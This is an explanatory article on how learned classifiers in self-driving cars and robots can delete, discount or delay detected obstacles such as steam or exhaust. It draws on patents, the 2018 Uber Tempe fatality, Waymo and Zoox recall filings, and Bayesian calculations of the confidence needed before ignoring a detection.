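# When a learned classifier may remove an obstacle from a machine's plan

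## How a detected obstacle can disappear before the machine plans its path

Automated cars, delivery robots and driverless farm machines navigate in broadly the same way. Sensors measure the surroundings, perception software turns the measurements into a list or map of things to avoid, and software called a planner uses it to choose the machine's path and speed. Some of the detections are of harmless things, such as steam, exhaust, spray or plastic bags, and some are sensor ghosts, which are detections of things that were never there. Designers therefore use classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples to sort detections into kinds, to remove some of them. Removal here means any step in which a learned component deletes, discounts or delays a detection so that the planner does not fully act on it.

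A driverless car is travelling down a cold city street when its lidar, a laser scanner, detects a roughly person-sized cluster of points in the lane thirty metres ahead. A classifier labels the same patch of the camera image as steam. The car can usually drive through steam, but if the label is wrong, or if someone is standing in the steam, the car will hit whoever is there.

*Planning Accommodations For Particulate Matter* (Beller, 2021), a patent application for the robotaxi company Zoox, works through almost this case. The application shows what Zoox wanted to protect, which is not necessarily what its cars run, but it is unusually explicit about how a car might decide to drive toward something its lidar has detected.

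### From laser pulse to path

A lidar fires laser pulses, times their reflections and turns each one into a point in three dimensions. Boyko and Zhu explain in *Using geometric features and history information to detect features* (2014), a Google patent, that a feature in the resulting point map need not be solid. Water droplets in a car's exhaust reflect the pulses, most noticeably on cold days, so the plume appears as a cloud with a shape and a position.

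Cameras supply what lidar lacks, such as the colour of a traffic light or the text of a sign, but *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) notes that they cannot measure distance directly. Radar measures velocity at once and works through fog, according to Waymo's *A Fog Blog* (2021). The road tests in *All Weather Perception* (2016) suggest that a camera cannot always settle what the lidar found, because plumes of exhaust and street steam that a person or a camera could barely see still produced significant lidar returns. In the scene above, the steam may barely show in the image, and the label may rest mostly on the absence of anything else.

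The next step is detection, which uses either of two kinds of detector. A learned object detector outputs boxes with a class and a score, such as "pedestrian, 0.8", for the kinds of object in its training data. A class-agnostic detector reports that something occupies a space without identifying it. One common class-agnostic method groups points into a cluster whenever a chain of short gaps connects them. Both kinds of detector discard evidence below a threshold. Autoware.Auto's *euclidean_cluster* accepts a cluster as an object only if it has more than a set number of points. In the open-source driving software Autoware, the default learned lidar detector keeps only objects that score at least 0.35, according to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*.

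Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Perception Simplex* that avoiding a collision does not strictly require knowing an obstacle's class. Let x_t be the vehicle's position at time t, D its destination and O_1 to O_M the regions that obstacles occupy. The trip succeeds if, at some time j within the horizon, x_j lies in D and no earlier x_t lies in any O_i. This condition depends only on the union of the regions, so the planner needs to know which space is occupied but not what occupies it. However, if the union includes a steam cloud that fills the lane and there is no way round it, no path to D counts as a success. Bansal and colleagues grant that classification improves driving.

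Tracking software then matches detections from one frame to the next, gives each object an identity and estimates its speed. This step can also drop a cluster. Autoware's tracker accepts up to twelve streams of detections, and a setting for each stream controls whether it can start a new track. An object that appears only in streams with this setting turned off is never tracked.

Track history can also keep a real obstacle from being discarded. In their patent, Boyko and Zhu locate a vehicle's rear surface by looking for the highest density of points. They note that this goes wrong with a low flatbed pickup, because the densest points lie on the back of the cab and the bed behind it can be mistaken for exhaust. The system therefore keeps parts it has tracked persistently, regardless of the geometry. But the patent also treats an earlier exhaust label as very strong evidence for discarding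 a cluster that has drifted free of its vehicle, so an early mistake could lead to later ones.

The classifier combines several clues to choose a label. Beller lists the height of the object's lower edge above the road, its distance from another vehicle's tailpipe, its size and shape, whether it shrinks as it drifts, and whether a map shows a manhole that sometimes steams. A later patent from Zoox (2026) describes comparing radar with lidar returns to identify what it calls a non-impeding object.

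*Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2022) tests a method that uses such clues. The method looks within two or three metres of the back of each detected vehicle and labels points as gas if they float above the ground and reflect less than 1% of the sensor's maximum. It then searches for drifting clouds near places where it found gas in the previous 150 time steps, or about 7.5 seconds. On 1,380 urban scans with hand-drawn boxes around the vehicles, the method found 75% of the gas points, and 92% of the points it labelled gas were gas. These are percentages of points, not obstacles, so they do not give the chance of erasing a pedestrian. Although the exhaust rule itself needed no training, errors in learned vehicle detectors made it less accurate. When the researchers replaced hand-drawn boxes with the output of two such detectors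 on a second dataset, the share of correct gas labels fell from 92% to 74% with one and 81% with the other.

The planner receives only what remains after obstacles are removed. In Beller's scheme, it also receives the probability that a detected object is a cloud. The car keeps its course and speed if that probability is high, slows to a preset speed such as 10 miles per hour if it is middling, and stops if it is low. Beller offers 95% and 99% as possible thresholds for driving on, but also gives an example in which the car resumes its original plan at 90%, so these numbers should be read as examples rather than settings.

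Whether an obstacle disappears entirely from the planner's input can depend on where in this chain it is removed. Autoware sends its planner both the tracked objects and a separate cloud of obstacle points, so a cluster dropped from the object list may still reach the planner as points. By default, a geometric filter prepares the point cloud by removing the ground. Autoware also offers a learned network that replaces this filter and labels every point, and the clustering then uses those labels too. With that option on, one mistake by the network can affect both the object list and the point cloud.

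### The forms that removal takes

The simplest way for a detected obstacle to disappear is for the software to delete it. Boyko and Zhu discard exhaust points before the car makes its avoidance decisions, and Autoware's *Perception component design* excludes smoke, vapour, water splashes, newspapers and plastic bags from the obstacles that its point cloud should contain. Some deletions only remove duplicates. *Systems and methods for path planning of autonomous vehicles* (2025), a patent, describes a system that runs a sensitive detector that doesn't classify objects alongside a more precise one that does. The system deletes an unclassified obstacle when a classified object covers enough of its area. The threshold can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.95 or more, and when the coverage is only partial, the system enlarges the classified object's box to cover the rest. This is harmless unless a later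 step drops the classified object, because the duplicate that might have stopped the car has already been deleted.

Aurora (2021), a developer of driverless trucks, takes the opposite approach. Its software first explains every measurement it can, then turns the remainder into generic objects and passes them to the planner. Aurora's *Seeing with Superhuman Clarity* (2026) still lists a "Remainder Explainer" among the truck's perception layers. A box that falls off a pickup becomes a generic object, and the truck stops for it. But the software may also explain measurements as exhaust, and if it mistook the box for exhaust, the box would not be in the remainder and would lose this protection.

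Lowering an obstacle's collision cost leaves it on the planner's map but reduces the penalty for hitting it. Planners commonly score each candidate path for safety, comfort and progress and choose the path with the lowest total cost. Beller lets the safety cost fall as the probability of steam rises. Rasekhipour's *Prioritized Obstacle Avoidance in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* assigns different costs to different obstacles for a narrower purpose, to choose the least harmful path once a crash is unavoidable. When a crash is avoidable, a low cost can in effect permit the planner to hit the obstacle, as in a Waymo car's 2024 collision with a utility pole. Reviewers can easily overlook this form of removal because the obstacle still appears in every log.

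Software can also wait for confirmation over several frames, which filters out brief false detections but leaves less distance for braking. The 2025 patent on path planning describes tracking objects over periods of 100 to 500 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a machine would travel between 1.4 and 7 metres if a rule held an obstacle back from the planner for that long. The effect of the wait depends on what the machine does in the meantime. Beller describes a car that loses time instead of braking distance. It finds an object 100 metres ahead, puts the chance that it is a cloud at 20%, slows to 10 miles per hour to gather more data, and speeds up again only when the estimate has risen to 90%.

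Software can drop a real obstacle because it judges the obstacle irrelevant to the path. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, from the open-source driving project that Baidu started, describes using a map to discard lidar points outside the road before detection begins. *Dig into Apollo Prediction*, a set of notes on the project's code, describes a later step that marks obstacles as ones to ignore, consider or treat with caution. *Methods for Obstacle Filtering for a Non-Nudge Planning System*, another patent, describes a planner that selects some obstacles and ignores the rest. Dropping an obstacle as irrelevant is removal in the strict sense when the decision depends on a learned prediction, for instance that a pedestrian on the kerb will stay there. Filtering by a fixed map boundary doesn't qualify, because it involves nothing learned.

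All of this differs from a missed detection, where no component reported the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues surveyed four investigation reports on fatal collisions under automated control. In three, the system had not detected the obstacle, which was a truck in one case, a white semi-trailer in another and a crash attenuator (a roadside cushion) in the third. In the fourth, the system had detected a pedestrian, but changes in the classification led it to ignore her. A better sensor might have helped in the first three cases but would have done little in the fourth, because the system had already detected the pedestrian.

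It is not always clear whether a learned component discarded an obstacle or the sensors lost it. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, Zoox reported that when its vehicle was stationary or moving at under half a metre per second, it could lose track of a person lying right beside it and then drive off. The company found the fault after an e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi in San Francisco and fell next to it; the robotaxi began to move but did not touch the rider. The report does not say whether a learned component or the sensors caused the loss, and the remedy would depend on which it was.

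### Two errors and two kinds of design

A removal rule can fail in two ways. A false removal deletes something the machine should have avoided. A needless stop, also called phantom braking on the road, is when the machine brakes or halts for something harmless or absent. Fog can cause both errors at once. In the simulations of *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024), dense fog shortened the range at which lidar could detect real objects and produced false detections of vehicles and pedestrians.

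Low precision and low recall have different consequences for a steam classifier than for an obstacle detector. Aurora defines recall as the share of real objects that a system finds and precision as the share of its labels that are correct. It warns that low precision may make a truck stop suddenly for exhaust, which is true of an obstacle detector. For a classifier that looks for steam, needless stops come from low recall. Low precision is the dangerous error, because it means that some of what the classifier labels as steam is something else.

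Stopping is usually the safe state. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* observes that in a static world a vehicle can guarantee that it avoids obstacles by braking just before its stopping path would touch one. It doesn't need to know what the obstacle is. NVIDIA adds that this constraint alone would not give a comfortable ride. Real roads are also not static, so a car that brakes hard for steam may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance creates a new danger. Warehouse vehicles moving at walking pace face less of this risk, although an unnecessary stop can still throw a load or block an exit.

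In a default-deny design, anything detected in the path blocks the machine, whatever label a classifier gives it, even though this causes needless stops. The alternative is an override policy, which states when learned perception may relax the conservative plan. Beller's thresholds are a simple example.

Many systems add a safety layer, a simple and analysable part that checks the main driving software and can stop the machine. When the safety layer rejects the software's planned action and brakes, that is an intervention. Papers on the Simplex architecture, a family that includes Bansal and colleagues' design, call this an override, which is easily confused with an override policy, which makes the machine less cautious. In CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), Zoox describes a collision check with its own perception that can intervene against the main system's planned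 path. If that check treats steam as solid, it will stop the car even after the main classifier has dismissed the steam as an obstacle. Designers must therefore also decide whether a classifier may remove obstacles within the safety layer.

Even if the car on the cold street correctly identifies the cloud as steam, the lane may not be empty. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* reports few spurious fog returns along lines of sight that meet a solid object at moderate range, so a dense patch of them is some evidence that nothing solid stands close behind. But according to the 2024 fog simulations, fog points may also replace genuine ones. The designer has to decide in advance what must be true before the car may ignore this detection.

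## What has gone wrong when hazards were ignored and when machines stopped for nothing

Most public evidence of these failures comes from two kinds of document. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates a few crashes and publishes long reports on them. Manufacturers file much shorter recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they decide that their vehicles have a safety defect. For a company that owns its whole fleet of robotaxis, a recall usually means a software update. Waymo's recall reports leave the cause field blank or mark it "not reported", so readers can learn from them that a car drove into something but not whether a classifier had dismissed it. The best evidence of a dismissed obstacle therefore comes from an older crash that the NTSB reconstructed second by second.

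### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road lit by streetlights, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, and one employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

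According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then travelling at 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres away from her. The system tracked her until the crash but never settled on what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
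| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Static; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
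| 1.5 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The labels mattered because the software used them to predict movement. It combined a goal typical of the object's class, such as driving along a lane, with the object's tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using that history. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as static and considered it a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. The software therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object that was either standing still or about to travel along the next lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from the measured speed of someone it had continuously labelled as a pedestrian, and it never gave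 her that label.

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer to the right around her. At 1.2 seconds it predicted that she would be fully in the car's path, and the planned manoeuvre no longer worked. Uber defined this as an emergency because avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or a rate of change in deceleration of more than 5 m/s³. In an emergency the software held back the brakes for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and told investigators that it had added the delay out of concern that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

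The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation from these figures, the car lost the distance it needed to stop while the labels were changing, before the delay began. Under Uber's own limits, a car at 44.6 mph that increases its braking at 5 m/s³ until it reaches 7 m/s² stops in about 42 metres, ignoring any lag in the brakes. Uber's car was about 50 metres from the woman when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, and about 22 metres from her when the delay began, at 1.2 seconds. It could therefore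 have stopped short of her if it had recognised the danger at 2.6 seconds, but not at 1.2.

The delay still mattered, because a car that slows can give a pedestrian time to walk clear. Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The brakes would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensor performance, so these results are probably optimistic.

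Volvo's emergency braking might have served as a safety layer, but Uber's car deactivated it whenever Uber's own system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving and changed its own software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's label changed. It also allowed the software to brake to its limit even when braking could reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it.

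The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, not the classifier. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. The case is still a clear example of removal, because changes in classification made the planner discount someone the sensors had detected in good time. The one-second delay, however, was a fixed rule rather than a learned judgement.

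### A pole with a low damage score

Waymo's software also appears to have discounted an obstacle without deleting it. On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The collision damaged the car but injured nobody. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), submitted on June 10, the company listed four conditions that all had to hold for a collision with a pole or a similar permanent object:

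1. The object stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system had assigned the object a low damage score.
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over near it.
4. Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

The low damage score is the evidence that the perception system discounted the pole rather than missed it, because it could not have scored the pole without first detecting something there. Waymo does not define the score or explain why the pole's was low, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. Such an estimate would help a car drive through leaves or over a plastic bag. If a pole received the same low score, the planner would have little reason to steer around it.

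A hard road edge on the map, or a dustbin next to the pole, might have hidden the mistake by keeping the car clear, even if its perception system had misjudged the pole completely. The software could therefore have given low scores to many poles without a collision to reveal it. Anyone who judges a removal rule by its collisions alone will miss both these cases and the rule's dependence on a map that may be incomplete. Waymo updated the software to improve its response to poles and added hard road edges near poles where the map lacked them.

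The evidence is less clear for Waymo's collisions with gates and chains. On May 13, 2024, eight days before the car hit the pole, NHTSA opened an investigation into collisions with such objects. It cited seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more, the last on December 11, 2024. None of the sixteen caused an injury.

Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), it attributed the collisions to how its system had detected the object or responded to the detection. The system may, for example, have missed a chain so thin that it produced few lidar points, or detected a gate and then discounted it. Waymo does not divide the sixteen collisions between these explanations, so the filing does not establish that the system removed an obstacle from its plan in any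 of them. The filing shows that the problem lasted for about two years in a working fleet. Waymo says that it had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement when the investigation began, and that the software it released in November 2024 significantly reduced the likelihood of hitting them.

Uber's test cars also had some trouble with thin objects. Before the Tempe crash, one hit a bent bollard leaning from a bicycle lane into its lane. The NTSB did not state in its summary of that incident whether the software had detected the bollard.

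The number of vehicles in a recall reflects the size of the affected fleet, so it is a poor guide to how often an error happens. Waymo estimated in the pole and gate filings that 100% of the affected vehicles had the defect, since they all ran the same software. A single collision with a pole led to a recall of 672 vehicles, and sixteen collisions with gates and chains led to a recall of 1,212.

### Hazards that another aim outweighed

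In other cases the car detected a reason to stop, but another factor then determined what it did. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars correctly stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on while the signals were still active.

Waymo explained the sequence in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its cars had a feature that helped them avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. With this method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it moved off to get out of the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour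 before the prediction method changed.

The first known event was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo knew of twelve traffic citations related to the fault and reported no collisions. Until Waymo sent out a correction in November, the software gave higher priority to not blocking other vehicles than to staying stopped for a school bus.

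This correction may not have been enough. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes a new NHTSA inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles that had passed, or might pass, stopped school buses. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

The school-bus fault is close to removal but does not quite match the definition, because the software discounted a legal signal to stop rather than a detected object. It is still relevant to any override policy, because a prediction about someone else's intentions let the car move while the original reason for stopping was still present and detectable. A different prediction fault led Zoox to recall software on 270 vehicles in May 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025).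 CarComplaintData's *Recall 25E029000* (2025) reproduces the defect description, in which a Zoox car could wrongly predict the movement of another vehicle that approached slowly from the side and stopped, and might then be unable to avoid a crash. Detecting the other vehicle was not enough to prevent a crash if the planner received a wrong forecast of its position.

Waymo's flooded-road recall involves a hazard that a car detected but responded to too weakly. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

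In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covered 3,791 vehicles, Waymo said that its cars may slow but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. Waymo does not say that a classifier judged the water to be shallow or harmless, so the filing is not evidence that a classifier removed the hazard from the car's plan. It does show a weakness in policies that treat slowing down as a safe response to uncertainty. The car in Beller's patent application slows down for possible steam and can still stop if later evidence suggests a real obstacle, but a car already in deep water can no longer avoid the hazard by stopping. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads where and when the risk of flooding was high, rather than relying on better recognition.

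On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. In the July version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributed the defect to the cars wrongly prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

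That wording covers two different failures. The car may not have recognised the zone, or the planner may have discounted a zone the car did recognise because it treated another hazard as more urgent. Waymo addressed both possibilities with new software that recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher against other hazards and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25.

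The problem continued after the remedy. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Its reasons included three cars that had entered construction zones in Burlingame and one that had tried to get around a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall on November 19. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. A software update does not prove that a fault has gone, particularly when the fault lies in how the planner ranks one hazard against another and the next situation may combine them differently.

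### Hazards that passed out of view

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, about officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions but then temporarily lost sight of the officer. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the enthusiasts' website AutoSpies, gives more detail from the filing but is a weaker source than the filing itself. According to that article, the crash happened on May 8, 2026, after the car had stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

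Nothing had cancelled the instruction to stop. If the AutoSpies account is right, the car acted as though the instruction ended when the officer was no longer visible. The Zoox cars that could lose track of a person lying beside them had a similar fault. Zoox told NHTSA that this was highly unlikely while the car was moving, and that if a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and notify remote staff.

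In both cases the car assumed the space was free because it had detected nothing there. The Tempe car made a related mistake when it discarded a person's movement history because her label had changed. These cases suggest that a planner should forget an obstacle only when a sensor has measured that the space is empty, for example when a laser pulse passes through it and returns from a wall behind. If the sensor failed to measure the space, because a lorry was in the way or a person was too close and too low, the planner should keep the obstacle.

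### Smoke that the car should have avoided

Zoox's filing for its July 2026 recall describes a failure to detect a hazard, rather than another case of software dismissing one as harmless. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came to a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke, which firefighters had not marked with cones. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee.

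Zoox recalled the software on 105 vehicles, stating in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly in active emergency scenes. Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records and reported no injuries. It does not suggest that a classifier detected the smoke and then deleted it.

Better classification might not have prevented this incident. Even if the car had detected the smoke and labelled it correctly, software that doesn't treat smoke as an obstacle, as in Autoware's design, would still have sent it into the fire scene. Checking the smoke for solid objects would not have settled whether the car should be there. Steam from a manhole usually doesn't signal a hazard, but thick smoke across a road can mean that people and hoses are behind it. The classes in a removal rule have to be narrow enough to distinguish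 these cases.

### Stops with nothing in the way, and stops in the wrong place

The evidence on needless stops is harder to interpret. NHTSA has investigated complaints of phantom braking in Tesla and Honda cars with driver assistance, not robotaxis. Drivers can report that the car braked on an apparently empty road, but they usually cannot tell whether the system reacted to a shadow, a false sensor reading or a real vehicle in another lane. Complaint totals also depend on how many drivers write in, so they can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs, which a designer would need to know to compare needless stops with the risk of a false removal.

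Needless stops can cause rear-end crashes. According to NTSB's summary of Uber's records, Uber's test vehicles were in automated mode during 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. Another vehicle struck the test vehicle in 33 of these, and 25 of the 33 were rear-end crashes. The test vehicle struck something else in only two.

The figures show that other drivers often hit Uber's test cars from behind. This is consistent with the cars braking unexpectedly, but it does not establish a cause. The NTSB does not say that the cars had braked needlessly before any of the 25 crashes, and drivers also rear-end cars that have stopped for a red light or a queue. To link a rear-end crash to phantom braking, an investigator would need to know what the car braked for and whether it was really there.

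Robotaxis have also caused trouble by standing still, and reports of this often involve emergency crews. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents up to March 2026 in which police officers or other emergency workers had to take control of Waymo cars. One of the officers was responding to a mass shooting. In June, an officer moved a Waymo that was blocking crews on their way to a gas explosion at an apartment building.

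On July 8, 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to driverless-car developers about what the agency called a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency workers. NHTSA (2026) listed cases of cars driving straight into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identified Waymo, which then had driverless operations in 11 American cities, as the obvious target.

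Morrison described the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes as a "functional insufficiency". In safety engineering, this means a hazard that arises because a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Morrison also rejected the idea that these scenes are rare "edge cases". NHTSA expected developers to present their solutions in meetings by the end of July and said it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns.

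The letter combines complaints that call for different fixes. A car that drives into an emergency scene does not stop readily enough. If a car blocks an ambulance because it stops too readily, a developer could make the software quicker to dismiss doubtful detections, but that could send more cars into emergency scenes. The published accounts do not report what the blocked-in or stationary cars had detected, so they do not show that any of them stopped for something harmless. Some may have stopped for a good reason but in a bad place. Those cars would need a way to leave the lane, such as pulling over, reversing or letting an officer move them, rather than software that ignores more detections.

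Other stops have nothing to do with perception. Silicon Canals reported that several Waymo cars got stuck in gridlock after the July 4 fireworks in San Francisco in 2026 and needed towing when their batteries ran out. Even a perfect classifier would not have freed them, because the traffic around them was real. Counting every stationary robotaxi as a needless stop would therefore exaggerate how much removing obstacles from the plan could help.

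Efforts to reduce unwanted stops have contributed to failures to stop when necessary. Uber delayed emergency braking by a second because of false alarms, and the delay applied even when one of its cars was about to hit a pedestrian. Waymo wanted its cars to avoid holding up buses, and some of them then drove past school buses with their stop arms out. Both companies were responding to a real problem, and neither general aim was unreasonable. But each measure could take effect when someone might be in front of the car and nothing had shown that the road was clear.

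### How each failure appears in the logs

Several of these failures would not appear in a log of the planner's final object list. The machine needs to record each stage's input and output, and the reason for any change between them. An engineer could look for the signs below in this record, including on trips that ended without a collision.

| Failure mode | Example | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
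| A new label erases an object's history | Tempe crash | One physical object has several labels within seconds, and its speed or predicted path resets at each change |
| A built-in delay holds back the brakes | Tempe crash | A gap of constant length separates the prediction of a collision from the first braking command |
| A low score makes a solid object unimportant | Waymo and the utility pole | The object is on the planned path throughout, but its score is low and the path does not bend |
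| The response to a recognised hazard is too weak | Waymo and the flooded road | Speed falls after the detection, but the car passes the last point at which it could have stopped |
| Another aim outranks a reason to stop | Waymo and the school buses | The car starts to move while the signal that stopped it is still active |
| The software treats a hidden hazard as gone | Waymo and the traffic officer | A track or instruction ends when the view is blocked, with no measurement that the space is clear |
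| The system does not recognise the hazard | Zoox and the heavy smoke | Raw sensor data show the hazard, but no matching detection exists until the car brakes late |
| The machine stops for something harmless or absent | Phantom braking | Hard braking follows a detection that soon disappears or that the other sensors contradict |

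## Setting the confidence needed for removal

For the car on the cold street, hitting a person is far worse than stopping for steam, so the classifier must be far more than 50% confident before the car ignores the cluster. The confidence needed can be calculated from how much worse the collision would be than the unnecessary stop.

### Driving on or stopping

Suppose the car can only drive on or stop. Let p be the probability that something solid is there, which includes a person standing inside real steam. Let H be the cost of hitting it and S the cost of a needless stop. Driving on has an expected cost, averaged over many such encounters, of p × H. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × S, because the stop is needless only if nothing solid is there. The car should drive on only if

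p × H < (1 − p) × S, or equivalently p < S / (S + H).

Suppose a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Then p must be below 1 in 10,001, so the car needs to be about 99.99% sure that the way is clear. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so the units don't matter.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient without further tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives a value to each of four outcomes: treating or not treating a patient who has TB, and treating or not treating one who doesn't. Only two differences between those values affect the answer. For the car, H is therefore the extra harm of driving on rather than stopping when the object is solid. If stopping would cause a rear-end crash, that harm reduces H.

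Needless stops can make people trust a system less. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that automatically pulls up to avoid hitting the ground. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection. The developers of a driverless car can likewise weaken its braking after too many false alarms, as Uber did with its one-second delay. False alarms matter less in a lift whose doors reopen when nobody is there, because passengers can nearly always take the stairs.

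### What a "harmless" verdict is worth

The probability p is how often an object is solid after the classifier has called it harmless. This differs from the classifier's error rate, which is how often it calls solid objects harmless. Calculating p from the error rate with Bayes' rule also requires the base rate, which is the share of all such clusters that are solid.

Suppose 2% of the clusters are solid and the rest are steam, and the classifier calls 0.5% of the solid clusters and 99.9% of the steam clusters harmless. Out of a million clusters, 20,000 are solid, and the classifier calls 100 of them harmless. The other 980,000 are steam, and it calls 979,020 of them harmless. Of the 979,120 "harmless" verdicts, 100 are wrong, so p is about 1.02 in 10,000. This is just above the threshold, so the car should still stop.

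Near roadworks, where barriers and workers are common, perhaps 20% of the clusters are solid. With the same error rates as before, 1,000 of the classifier's 800,200 "harmless" verdicts are now wrong, and p rises to about 12.5 in 10,000. That is more than twelve times the highest value at which the car may drive on.

The calculation is easier to reuse when written in odds. A "harmless" verdict multiplies the odds that an object is solid by 0.005/0.999, which divides them by about 200 wherever the car is. With these costs, the verdict is enough to justify removal only where fewer than about 1.96% of clusters are solid.

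How well the classifier recognises steam hardly affects p. If it recognised only 90% of steam instead of 99.9%, p would rise from 1.02 to 1.13 in 10,000, although the car would make many more needless stops. Halving the share of solid objects that it calls harmless would halve p. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because most of the clusters are steam. This classifier is right 99.9% of the time, but it is not good enough even if tests confirm its stated error rates.

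A classifier that outputs a probability instead of a verdict has the same problem, because its output reflects the base rate in its training data. If that rate was 2% and the car is now near roadworks, where the rate is 20%, the designer should convert both rates to odds and multiply the odds of the classifier's output by their ratio, 12.25. An output of 1 in 20,000 then becomes about 12 in 20,000. This correction assumes that steam and solid objects look the same in both places, which may not be true where dust and plastic sheeting are common.

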